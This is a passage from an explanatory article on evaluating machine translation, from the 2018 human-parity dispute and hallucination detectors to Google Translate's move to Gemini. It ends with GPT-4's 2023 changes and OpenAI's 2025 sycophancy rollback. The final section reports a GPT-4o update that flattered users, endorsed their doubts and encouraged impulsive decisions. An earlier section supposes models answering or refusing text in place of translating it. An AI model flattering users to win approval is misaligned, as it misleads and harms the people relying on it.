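The human translation's lead on originally Chinese text was significant, but Microsoft's lead on originally English text was not. The researchers then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings. When they analysed only the originally Chinese sentences, the human translation was significantly ahead, by about 5 points out of 100. This is the most damaging result for the claim because the reanalysis kept Microsoft's raters, scale and definition and removed only the unsuitable half of the test.

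The choice of raters also mattered. Professionals rated the human translations 1.05 higher than Microsoft's. Researchers rated them only 0.38 higher, and their preference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the researchers (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though both values are low.

Some of the human translations were poor. An English headline about a loft in downtown Los Angeles getting "a cozy makeover" had been translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA." Both professionals ranked this below Microsoft's version. Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output. In this example, the clumsy Chinese version had already introduced errors,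 but a weak human benchmark makes parity easier to reach whichever language the text was first written in.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, isolated the effect of context. They used only articles originally written in Chinese and hired professional translators with at least three years' experience. Four of them saw the Chinese and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and chose the better text. Both groups judged single sentences in random order and whole articles, and could declare a tie.

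| Question | Unit | Chose the human translation | Chose the machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Article | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Article | 99 | 44 |

When judging the accuracy of single sentences, even professionals chose the machine translation slightly more often than the human one, though the difference was not significant. When judging whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way of keeping names consistent. Raters in Microsoft's test could not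 penalise the inconsistency because they also saw each sentence separately.

Läubli and colleagues were surprised that the human translation won more clearly on English quality than on meaning, because fluency had been the main strength of neural systems. They suggested that the bilingual raters, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been lenient towards literal translations.

The claim of parity with professional translators on Chinese news did not hold up in the re-tests, but a narrower, nontrivial claim did. On isolated sentences, raters' judgments did not show that the human translation was more accurate. The system was also far better than Google Translate in Toral's rankings, and it won 74 of the 178 article comparisons in which the raters had a preference. Both re-tests were small, covered one translation direction and had modest agreement between raters, so they are better evidence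 that a gap existed than of its size.

Toral and colleagues recommended testing only on text originally written in the source language, using professional translators as raters, judging whole documents, and having experienced professionals translate the test set from scratch. Further claims followed anyway, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined those made at WMT 2019.

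### Marking errors instead of scoring sentences

Professional raters still had to reduce everything they noticed to one score or choice. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) asked them to mark each error instead. The raters highlight the wrong words, name a category (such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style) and say how serious the error is. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and any other minor error adds 1. Matters of taste add nothing. Raters mark at most five errors in a sentence, and a sentence too garbled to analyse gets 25 points.

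An example from Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, shows how this works. The Italian *Non parliamo italiano* means "We don't speak Italian", and the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" A rater could mark it like this:

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" for "Italian" | Accuracy, mistranslation | Major | 5 |
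| "I" for "We" | Accuracy, mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "!" for "." | Fluency, punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 10.1, and lower is better. Another rater might call "I" a minor error, which would bring the total to 6.1, so the method still involves judgement. But a reader can see what the raters disagree about, which is impossible when one person gives a sentence 25 out of 100 and another gives it 40.

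Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to the leading entries from WMT 2020, with human translations mixed in. Six professional translators worked on each language direction, and three of them rated each sentence with the whole document in view. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last, behind eight machine systems, but the experts ranked it ahead of all eight. The system the crowd workers had ranked second came second to last. For English to German, the competition's raters had ranked a deliberately free human translation last of ten, while the experts ranked it third, ahead of every machine.

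Part of this came from the raters' instructions, since the crowd workers had compared the Chinese–English output with another human translation without seeing the Chinese. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals score the output from 0 to 6, the scale Google had used in 2016. For English to German, the crowd's average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals' ranking of systems mostly matched the one from error marking, so expertise mattered more than the scoring method for ranking systems. For individual sentences, the two professional methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, so the evidence for error marking is stronger for ranking systems than for judging single sentences.

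In the marked errors, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human translators did for English to German, and 1.9 times as many for Chinese to English. They lost fewer points than people did for adding content in both language pairs. For omissions, they lost fewer for Chinese to English and slightly more for English to German. Dropped words, an old complaint about neural systems, no longer separated the best ones from human translators by 2020.

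Such tests take a lot of expert time. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reliably ranking these closely matched systems would take about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Google's 2016 test used 500 sentences per direction.

### What BLEU misses and what challenge sets add

Almost every automatic metric matched the experts' rankings of the machine systems better than the competition's crowd ratings did. Freitag and colleagues scored how closely each metric's ranking matched the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. BLEU and other simple metrics scored about average.

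When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the rankings, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics could roughly rank the machines but could not show that the human translations were better than all of them. For simple metrics like BLEU, much of this failure comes from their dependence on the wording of a reference, because an excellent but free human translation can score lower than a literal machine one. Hassan and colleagues had relied on raters because they considered comparison with references "nearly useless" for judging translations close to human quality.

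BLEU also penalises a harmless synonym as heavily as a serious mistranslation, as it would have done with *inquiété* (worried) and *attiré* (attracted) in Google's test. Because it counts matches sentence by sentence, a translation that gives one app three names in the same article loses points only for the individual words that fail to match.

Challenge sets, such as the 108 English–French sentences by Isabelle and colleagues, test directly for particular faults and can be used to compare a system with its replacement. In October 2016, Isabelle and colleagues ran an early 35-sentence version on Google Translate's old French system, which passed four. Two months later, its neural successor passed 68% of the full set. The two sets differed, but the gap is too large for the choice of sentences to explain.

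Results by category can reveal a loss inside an overall gain. When a noun stood between the subject and its verb, the phrase-based system got the verb agreement wrong in all three sentences, while a neural system trained on the same data got it right in all three. But the phrase-based system translated three of six common idioms correctly and the neural one translated none. Google's much larger system got two right. The phrase-based system probably did better because its phrase table can store a whole idiom. Six idioms are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who saw those results would know to test more, which the overall BLEU score gave no reason to do.

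A challenge set can also be run again on a live service whose developer does not announce every change. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) tested Google Translate and its competitor DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. The method's main limit is that it tests only for faults somebody has already thought of. Isabelle and colleagues presented their set as a supplement to ordinary test sets, which are still needed to predict performance on new text. *ACES* (2022) used the same method to test translation metrics, with deliberately wrong translations in 146 language pairs.

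### Which tools detect hallucinations

Because average scores hardly register hallucinations, researchers have built tools to flag them one by one. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the main proposals on the 3,415 suspicious German–English translations that professional translators had labelled for them. Most proposals failed:

- One program looked for repeated phrases. It raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations.
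- Another looked for one translation that the system had given to several different sources. It flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.
- A third flagged translations that shared almost nothing with the human reference, as earlier work on unfamiliar text had done. It flagged two out of 1.3 million.
- A fourth measured how much attention the network paid to the marker at the end of the source. Nearly everything it flagged was a correct translation.

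Quality estimation, which scores a translation without a human reference, was not a reliable way to find hallucinations either. Guerreiro and colleagues tested COMET-QE, then the leading tool of this kind, a network trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. It was good at finding ordinary errors but found fewer than half as many hallucinations as the simple measures of the translation model's own uncertainty. Its training data contained few terrible translations, which is probably why it could not tell a bad translation from a disastrous one.

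The best detector that needed no reference was a by-product of translating, the average log-probability that the system gave to its own output:

score = (1/L) × Σ_k log P(y_k | y_1 … y_{k−1}, x)

Here x is the source, y_k is the k-th piece of the translation, and L is the number of pieces. Dividing by L corrects for length. If the network gives its chosen piece a probability of 0.98, the logarithm is −0.02. If the probability is only 0.37, the logarithm is −0.99. The average therefore drops as the network makes more uncertain choices. This detector did about as well as a version of COMET that used the human reference.

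Dale and colleagues then tried newer detectors on the same translations. In the table, the ranking score is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more likely to be one than a random other translation, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | Ranking score, all types | Precision, all types | Ranking score, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
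|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |
| COMET with a human reference | 83.4 | 19.2% | 87.7 | 12.6% |
| Average log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Share of the output that depends on the source | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| Similarity in meaning, measured by a separate network | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |

Log-probability, the filter rated best in 2022, helped only modestly overall. About one in 11 of the labelled translations was a hallucination, compared with one in seven of those the filter flagged. It helped far more when the task was to find fully detached hallucinations, where nearly one in three flagged translations was a real case. LaBSE, a separate network that represents sentences from different languages so that similar meanings lie close together, did considerably better and needs no access to the translator's internals.

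The fourth detector's result in the table conflicts with the finding by Xu and colleagues that the source's share was slightly higher in hallucinations. The two groups used different methods to divide the credit, and Xu and colleagues measured English–Chinese hallucinations that followed from small changes to the source. Nobody has yet settled which difference explains the conflict, so a low source share is a useful sign of hallucination in Dale's data but not an established sign in general. All the figures in the table come from one small German–English network and may not carry over to the language models that many people now use to translate.

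### How WMT tested systems in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 WMT had adopted much of the advice that followed the parity claim. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, including language models and popular online translators. They gave the systems whole documents and chose texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. Professional annotators marked errors. In most languages they then gave an overall score from 0 to 100 instead of categorizing each error as in Freitag's scheme, which takes longer.

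Automatic evaluation had not kept up as well. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic evaluators with the human judgements from this competition. Large language models were the best judges of which translation system was better overall, but three simpler measures, which compare the output with a human reference, were better at scoring individual passages. One of these, chrF, dates from 2015 and counts matching sequences of characters, much as BLEU does with words. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and could not fully explain it. It matters when looking for rare, serious errors, because a judge that picks the better system may still miss the passages that system gets wrong.

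Challenge sets in the same study showed that automatic evaluators could still give good scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. COMET-QE had the same weakness on hallucinations three years earlier. The evaluators' scores also matched human judgments poorly for languages with little data, and the evaluators were far worse than people at marking the exact words that were wrong.

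Developers now build such judges into the translators as well. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a language model produced several translations of each passage, and other language models compared them in pairs and voted for the best. In tests on the 2025 data, this clearly beat scoring each translation separately. It probably improves translations, but it weakens automatic testing, because the system has already chosen the output that a judge prefers. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), in which the competition's organisers ranked systems by automatic metrics, warned of an expected bias towards systems that use quality estimates to choose their output. It said the later human ranking would replace its own. Google had met a simpler form of the problem in 2016, when training for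 BLEU raised BLEU scores but left human ratings unchanged.

For 2026, WMT (2026) decided that people would evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers, without first using metrics to remove the weaker ones. It also introduced contrastive evaluation, in which raters compare competing translations, much as Google's raters did in 2016. The conference's 2026 paper on automatic evaluators, cited in the translation model paper *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled *Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators*. If small models can judge translations well, far more developers can afford to check their output automatically, though these models may also overrate fluent, irrelevant text, as larger ones do.

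The 2026 test departed from the earlier advice in one respect. Toral and colleagues had asked for reference translations made from scratch, but the references WMT offered to automatic evaluators were machine translations that people had corrected or that programs had selected and reviewed. A corrected machine translation tends to keep the machine's wording, so metrics that rely on it will probably score systems with similar wording higher.

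## Google Translate's move to Gemini, 2024 to 2026

Google was already moving Translate from dedicated translation networks to general language models, first PaLM 2 and then Gemini, when WMT ranked the two kinds of system together in 2025. This was the service's second architecture replacement in ten years. The first, in 2016, took about ten weeks for the main languages, but in September 2026 the older networks still translated text for many users.

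### A gradual switch

The first large step added languages without replacing anything. *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024) announced in June that Google was using PaLM 2 to add languages including Cantonese, NKo and Tamazight, the service's largest expansion ever. The total rose to 243, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google uses AI to bring 110 new languages to Translate* (2024). Google Translate had never offered these languages, so their translations could not get worse. But many of them have little translated text to learn from, and few outsiders can check the output.

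Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* dates the launch of Google's live speech translation to late August 2025. At the launch, Google credited Gemini models with "huge strides" in Translate's quality. Translate was therefore already using Gemini for some translations, and outsiders cannot date this switch as they can the one in 2016.

Later that year, some iPhone users found a menu at the top of the app that let them choose between "Advanced" and "Fast". Advanced was the default, and Google described it as suited to complex translations, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reported that Advanced used Gemini and worked only between English and French or Spanish.

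Yao (2025) made the main announcement for text on 12 December, in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. Gemini would now translate between English and nearly 20 languages, starting in the United States and India. Yao gave the example of "stole my thunder", which Gemini translated into a Spanish phrase about stealing all the limelight. The 2016 system had been weak on idioms.

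Mansfield (2026), in *Google Translate Now Lets You Choose*, reported that by January 2026 the alternative to Advanced was called "Classic". Classic was the neural design that had amazed people ten years earlier. In mid-September 2026, 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* ("Gemini-integrated Google Translate expands to Japan"), found the same choice in the Japanese Android app, but not yet on iPhones or the web. Google had not announced any expansion beyond the United States and India. Unlike in 2016, the app showed users which model was in use.

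Speech translation spread faster. Yao also announced a test version for headphones on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India. In June 2026 Google extended live translation, with a newer model, to the Android and iPhone apps worldwide in more than 70 languages (*Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*). Google released that model's successor, Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 2 December.

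### One model for many tasks

A dedicated translation network learns only from sentence pairs, so nobody has to tell it to translate. It computes the probability of each output piece y_k from the source x and the pieces already written:

P(y_k | x, y_1 … y_{k−1})

A general language model learns to predict the next piece in text of all kinds, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. It usually has no separate encoder. The instruction i, any surrounding context c, the source and the translation so far form one long sequence, which the model continues:

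P(y_k | i, c, x, y_1 … y_{k−1})

For example, *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University, used an instruction that described the model as a multilingual expert, named the two languages and asked for only the translation.

The context c can hold the rest of an article or the earlier part of a conversation. A model given the whole article can avoid errors such as the three names that Microsoft's 2018 system gave one app. Google's live speech model accepts up to 128,000 pieces of input, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). The instruction can also specify a formal tone or fixed terms, which would have required retraining or special adaptation in a dedicated network.

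A general model still uses softmax, so like the 2016 network it has no built-in way to leave a gap. Its design also doesn't separate the instruction from the source. Both are text in the same sequence, and the model has to learn from its training which words to obey and which to translate. A model trained to be helpful might answer the question "What time does the pharmacy open?" instead of translating it, or write a reply to an email that ends "Please reply in French". It might refuse to translate a threatening letter because its developers taught it not to write threats, or add a note explaining an idiom. A dedicated network is unlikely to do these things because its training data contains almost no answers, refusals or notes in place of translations.

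Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A refusal is obvious, and an added note usually is too, although a company that pastes translations straight into its website may publish the note. But "The pharmacy opens at nine" is fluent and on topic, so someone who cannot read the source would have no reason to doubt it.

### Errors found in language models

Wu, Liu and colleagues collected real errors of this kind from general language models. They call any output a hallucination if it departs from the instruction or from the source. This is broader than the definitions used for earlier systems, which covered only departures from the source. They divide the errors into four types:

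| Type | English source | Requested language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | "tbh i liked you blah blah blah" | Chinese | "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah." |
| Wrong language | "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)." | Japanese | 小型武器(1999年9月24日;2013年9月26日), labelled as Chinese |
| Invented addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." | Chinese | The speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
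| Repetition | A sentence about the location of a hotel | Chinese | A correct translation, then one character over and over |

In the first example, the model tidied up the message in English instead of translating it. The Tmall example is more worrying because the addition is plausible and the rest of the sentence is correct. The hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues studied in 2022 were often about an unrelated subject, such as friendly hotel staff. Detectors that compare the overall meaning of a translation with that of its source would probably rate the Tmall translation as good.

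The wrong-language example is weak because the output is also correct Japanese. Both languages write "small arms" and the dates with the same characters. The study's automatic check used a language model to identify the language of the output, without showing it the source or the requested language. Short phrases that are valid in two related languages can easily fail such a check, although linguists later reviewed the flagged cases.

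This matters for the totals, because wrong-language errors made up 69.2% of the cases from GPT-4o mini and 66.8% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among target languages, Portuguese, which models often confused with Spanish, had the most cases (1,025), followed by Japanese (784), while Chinese had 51. Some of the Portuguese and Japanese cases may not be errors.

All the sources were in English, so the typical user would be an English speaker writing to someone else. That user often could not tell Spanish from Portuguese and would learn of the mistake only from the recipient.

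The type of error also varied by model. Invented additions made up 68.8% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Replacing one general language model with another can therefore change the most common type of error, even if the design stays broadly the same.

### What the 33% to 58% figure measured

Seventeen language models hallucinated on between 33% and nearly 58% of the sentences in this study, except for one that reached 84%. The researchers had built the test set entirely from failures, so these figures do not show how often language models hallucinate when they translate. *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) wrongly presented them as if they did.

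Four commercial models each translated about four million English sentences, with one of 11 target languages assigned to each sentence, producing about 16 million translations. Three other language models then judged each translation, and professional linguists checked those that at least two judges had flagged. The test set consists of the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations. The 17 models then translated the source texts for these, so their scores show how often a model fails on text where a strong model has already hallucinated.

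The 5,435 hallucinations in 16 million translations amount to about one in every 3,000. This is a minimum, since the judges may have missed some. The rate was highest, at about 0.24% or one in 420, for texts under 50 characters, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and then rose again. Short texts give a model little context, but they are also the most likely to look the same in two languages, so part of the peak may come from the check rather than the model. Google Translate's users type many short fragments, so the rate for short texts probably matters more to them than the average.

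Google reported in June 2026 that its products translate more than a trillion words a month. At 20 words per sentence and one hallucination per 3,000 sentences, that would be about 17 million hallucinations a month. This figure is only an illustration, because the study did not test Google Translate and much of the service still used the older networks.

The ranking of the models is also less reliable than it looks. The three lowest rates were for GPT-4o mini (33.2%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.5%) and GPT-4o (33.6%), and the last two were also judges, which may have favored them. GPT-4o mini was at a disadvantage because the test set came from the failures of four models, including its own, so it had to translate texts it had already got wrong. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error, but the judges had already flagged those cases, so the agreement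 doesn't show how many errors they missed.

Leading language models had a hallucination rate of 0% on older test sets. Those sets came from the output of earlier networks, including the German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues labelled. They contain sentences that the earlier networks translated badly, and a model with a different design may translate those well but fail on others. A developer who used these sets to approve a switch to a language model would learn little about its new errors.

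A broader study, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023), compared dedicated multilingual networks with general language models, including ChatGPT, in more than 100 translation directions, as Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination* reported. The dedicated models, the older kind of system, hallucinated most in languages with little data and when translating out of English, at rates well above 10% in some directions. These rates show why an average over major languages would be a poor test of performance on the languages Google added in 2024, but they do not show how PaLM 2 performed on those languages.

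This doesn't show that general language models translate worse overall. Voss cited a 2026 report by the translation technology company Intento, in which a typical language model made 31 errors per 1,000 words, weighted by severity, compared with 58 for traditional translation engines. These figures are second-hand, from an article that misread the Alibaba study, but a lower error total is consistent with Google's reasons for switching.

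Hallucination also remains a concern. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) called it a critical obstacle to reliable use. They had professional translators mark hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs, giving developers far more data for building and testing detectors than the 3,415 translations available in 2022.

### Gemini 4 Live Translate: an earlier start and a longer delay

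Speech adds a difficulty that written text does not have. A live translator that waits for more of the sentence can choose better words, but it falls behind the speaker. Google acknowledged this trade-off when it released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026. In that month's model card, a document describing a model and its limits, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) defined two measures of delay:

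- Initial latency is the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech.
- Word-level latency is the average time from the end of each original word to the start of its translation.

Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, promised faster live translation. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported Google's claim that the wait had fallen from over three seconds to under two. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) took the exact figures from Google DeepMind's evaluation report:

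| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial latency | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds | 43% shorter |
| Word-level latency | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds | 20% longer |
| Translation quality score, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 higher |

Both results can be true of the same recording. A translation system can say an opening word such as "Today" almost at once, then pause until the verb arrives at the end of the original sentence, so the first sound comes earlier but most of the content comes later. The longer delay may also have helped the quality score, which would fit GeekRadar's report that results improved for language pairs with very different word order, such as English and Hindi. The three averages are not enough to show that it did.

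Google DeepMind introduced the word-level measure in June "to capture the most complete picture of translation delay". By that measure the new model is slower, although it starts earlier, which people notice first. For a listener following a talk, an extra 0.81 seconds may be a minor drawback if the wording is better. In a conversation, the listener needs the last words of a sentence before answering, and the earlier start does not make those words arrive sooner.

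The quality score comes from automatic error marking, a task that automatic evaluators at WMT 2025 did far worse than people. Google used 1,500 speech segments from 12 language pairs, an average of 125 per pair. If a particular error occurs in one segment out of 100, there is about a 28% chance that 125 segments contain no example of it. The 12 pairs are also a small share of those the app offers across more than 70 languages.

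This release replaced one Gemini speech model with another, so it was closer to a routine update than an architecture replacement. Even so, someone who checked only the start time would have recorded an improvement and missed the longer delay. Google DeepMind published both measurements, which allowed an outside reporter to find the conflict within two days.

### What Google published, and what users could keep

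Google published much stronger evidence about its own service when it replaced its translation system in 2016 than it did for the text part of its move to Gemini. In 2016 its engineers published human ratings of both the old and new systems, along with examples where the new one did worse. Yao supported the claim of "state-of-the-art" quality with a footnote that cited leading performance at WMT 2025 but did not name the model or compare it with the network that users already had.

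The WMT test was harder than Google's 2016 test and outsiders ran it, so it is good evidence that a Gemini model can translate very well. But a developer can configure the same model differently for a competition than for a free app that has to answer quickly. The test also did not count negative flips from Classic to Advanced.

Google also gave less detail about weaknesses than it had in 2016. Le and Schuster's 2016 post told the public what kinds of errors to expect, while Yao's post described improvements and asked for feedback. The model cards for live speech list some faults, including voices that change during a session and trouble distinguishing similar languages. For general weaknesses, they refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google built the translator. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card warns that its transcription models may hallucinate, but its list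 of faults for the translation model does not mention hallucination.

The move to Gemini also brought translation under a kind of safety assessment that nobody applied to the 2016 network. A Google policy sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind did not test the June release of the translator against these thresholds. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach them, and judged that the less capable translator was unlikely to reach them either. This is reasonable for capabilities such as helping with weapons, because a weaker model in the same family should be less dangerous. But the assessment does not measure how faithfully the model translates.

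Users had more choice in the second replacement. In 2016, people who missed a feature of the old system had only a workaround. From early 2026, users could switch to Classic wherever Google offered the menu, much as OpenAI kept an older model available in ChatGPT. Google's business customers could also choose between the standard neural model and a translation language model, according to Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings*. Google Cloud's *Choose the right Cloud Translation* described the neural model as the default, so business customers had to opt in to the language model, while app users with the menu got Gemini by default.

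Besides making it possible to switch back, keeping the old system can help catch or correct the new one's errors. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found that using a different kind of model as a fallback could substantially improve translation quality, since two designs are less likely to fail on the same sentence. An English speaker who receives a Japanese message can translate it with both Advanced and Classic and compare the results without reading any Japanese. If only one version mentions Tmall, the reader knows to ask about it. This resembles the English-to-English aids that worked best in Ki and colleagues' study, though they did not test this method.

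The comparison helps only if people make it, and someone who sees one fluent translation has little reason to open the menu. The label "Advanced" also suggests that the other version is worse. Google could run both models and warn the user when the meanings differ, but this would use more computing power and sometimes flag harmless differences in wording.

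## ChatGPT's model replacements in 2025 and 2026

Twice in 2025 OpenAI had to undo a change to its chatbot, ChatGPT, within days. In April it released an update that made GPT-4o, the default model since May 2024, flatter its users, then withdrew it. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Both times people complained that the model had got worse, which can mean that it has lost an ability or that it no longer uses the ability when asked in the usual way. Researchers had argued over that difference in 2023 when discussing GPT-4.

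### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By mid-2023 many regular users believed that GPT-4 had declined since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the fixed March and June versions that OpenAI offered to software developers. The June version was far worse at judging whether a number such as 17,077 is prime when told to think step by step. Headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

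All 500 numbers in the first version of that test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. They explained that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and isn't repeated. Fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly and shapes how the chatbot responds, so it can bring out or suppress an ability.

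They then gave both versions 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than one and themselves. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test made only of primes, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither has checked anything. Both would score 50% on an even mixture of primes and composites.

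Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's score still fell:

| GPT-4 version | Accuracy, asked for the answer only | Accuracy, asked to think step by step | Average length of the step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 638 characters |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% | 4 characters |

The June version got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the primes, because it called almost everything composite. The March version's 84% is compatible with the Princeton result because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the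 composites right, which is also 84%.

Some of GPT-4's written reasoning suggests that it worked this way, though the match does not prove it. For 19,997 it listed the divisors to try and stated that none of them worked, without doing a division. For 4,323 it wrongly wrote that 3 was not a divisor. The test therefore gives little reason to think that either version could check for primes properly, but it does show that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step.

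That change reduced accuracy more on another task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1 (13 gives 10, which gives 1). With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, the scores were 27.0% and 32.0%, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing steps. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a slightly different prompt could bring such abilities back. That is plausible, but a prompt that had worked in March still gave far fewer correct answers in June.

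The share of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote better code, but it would have broken software that fed its answers directly into another program.

Many answers could change even when the overall score changed little. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. From those figures, between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong. Some of those may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of the related model GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers changed between runs.

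### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was also new fine-tuning of an existing model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. It trains a pre-trained model to imitate good responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The weight given to each signal determines what the model learns.

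The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose training rates a reply by

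(1 − w) × quality + w × user approval

In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The weight on approval starts at zero, and quality gets the remaining weight. Two separate changes each raise the weight on approval by 0.2. With either change alone, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70. A team that tested the changes one at a time would have approved both.

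OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also checked its personality and general usefulness. The results of these offline tests generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to do. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

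Some of the staff who talk to each new model before release reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague impression against good test results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

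The trial was a weaker check than it looked because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and preferences between paired answers, and the update had been trained on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will probably win it in a trial too. When Google trained for BLEU in 2016, human ratings remained as a separate check, but OpenAI had trained on human ratings. Users' approval is also a poor guide to faults they do not notice, as the studies of fluent mistranslations found.

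OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

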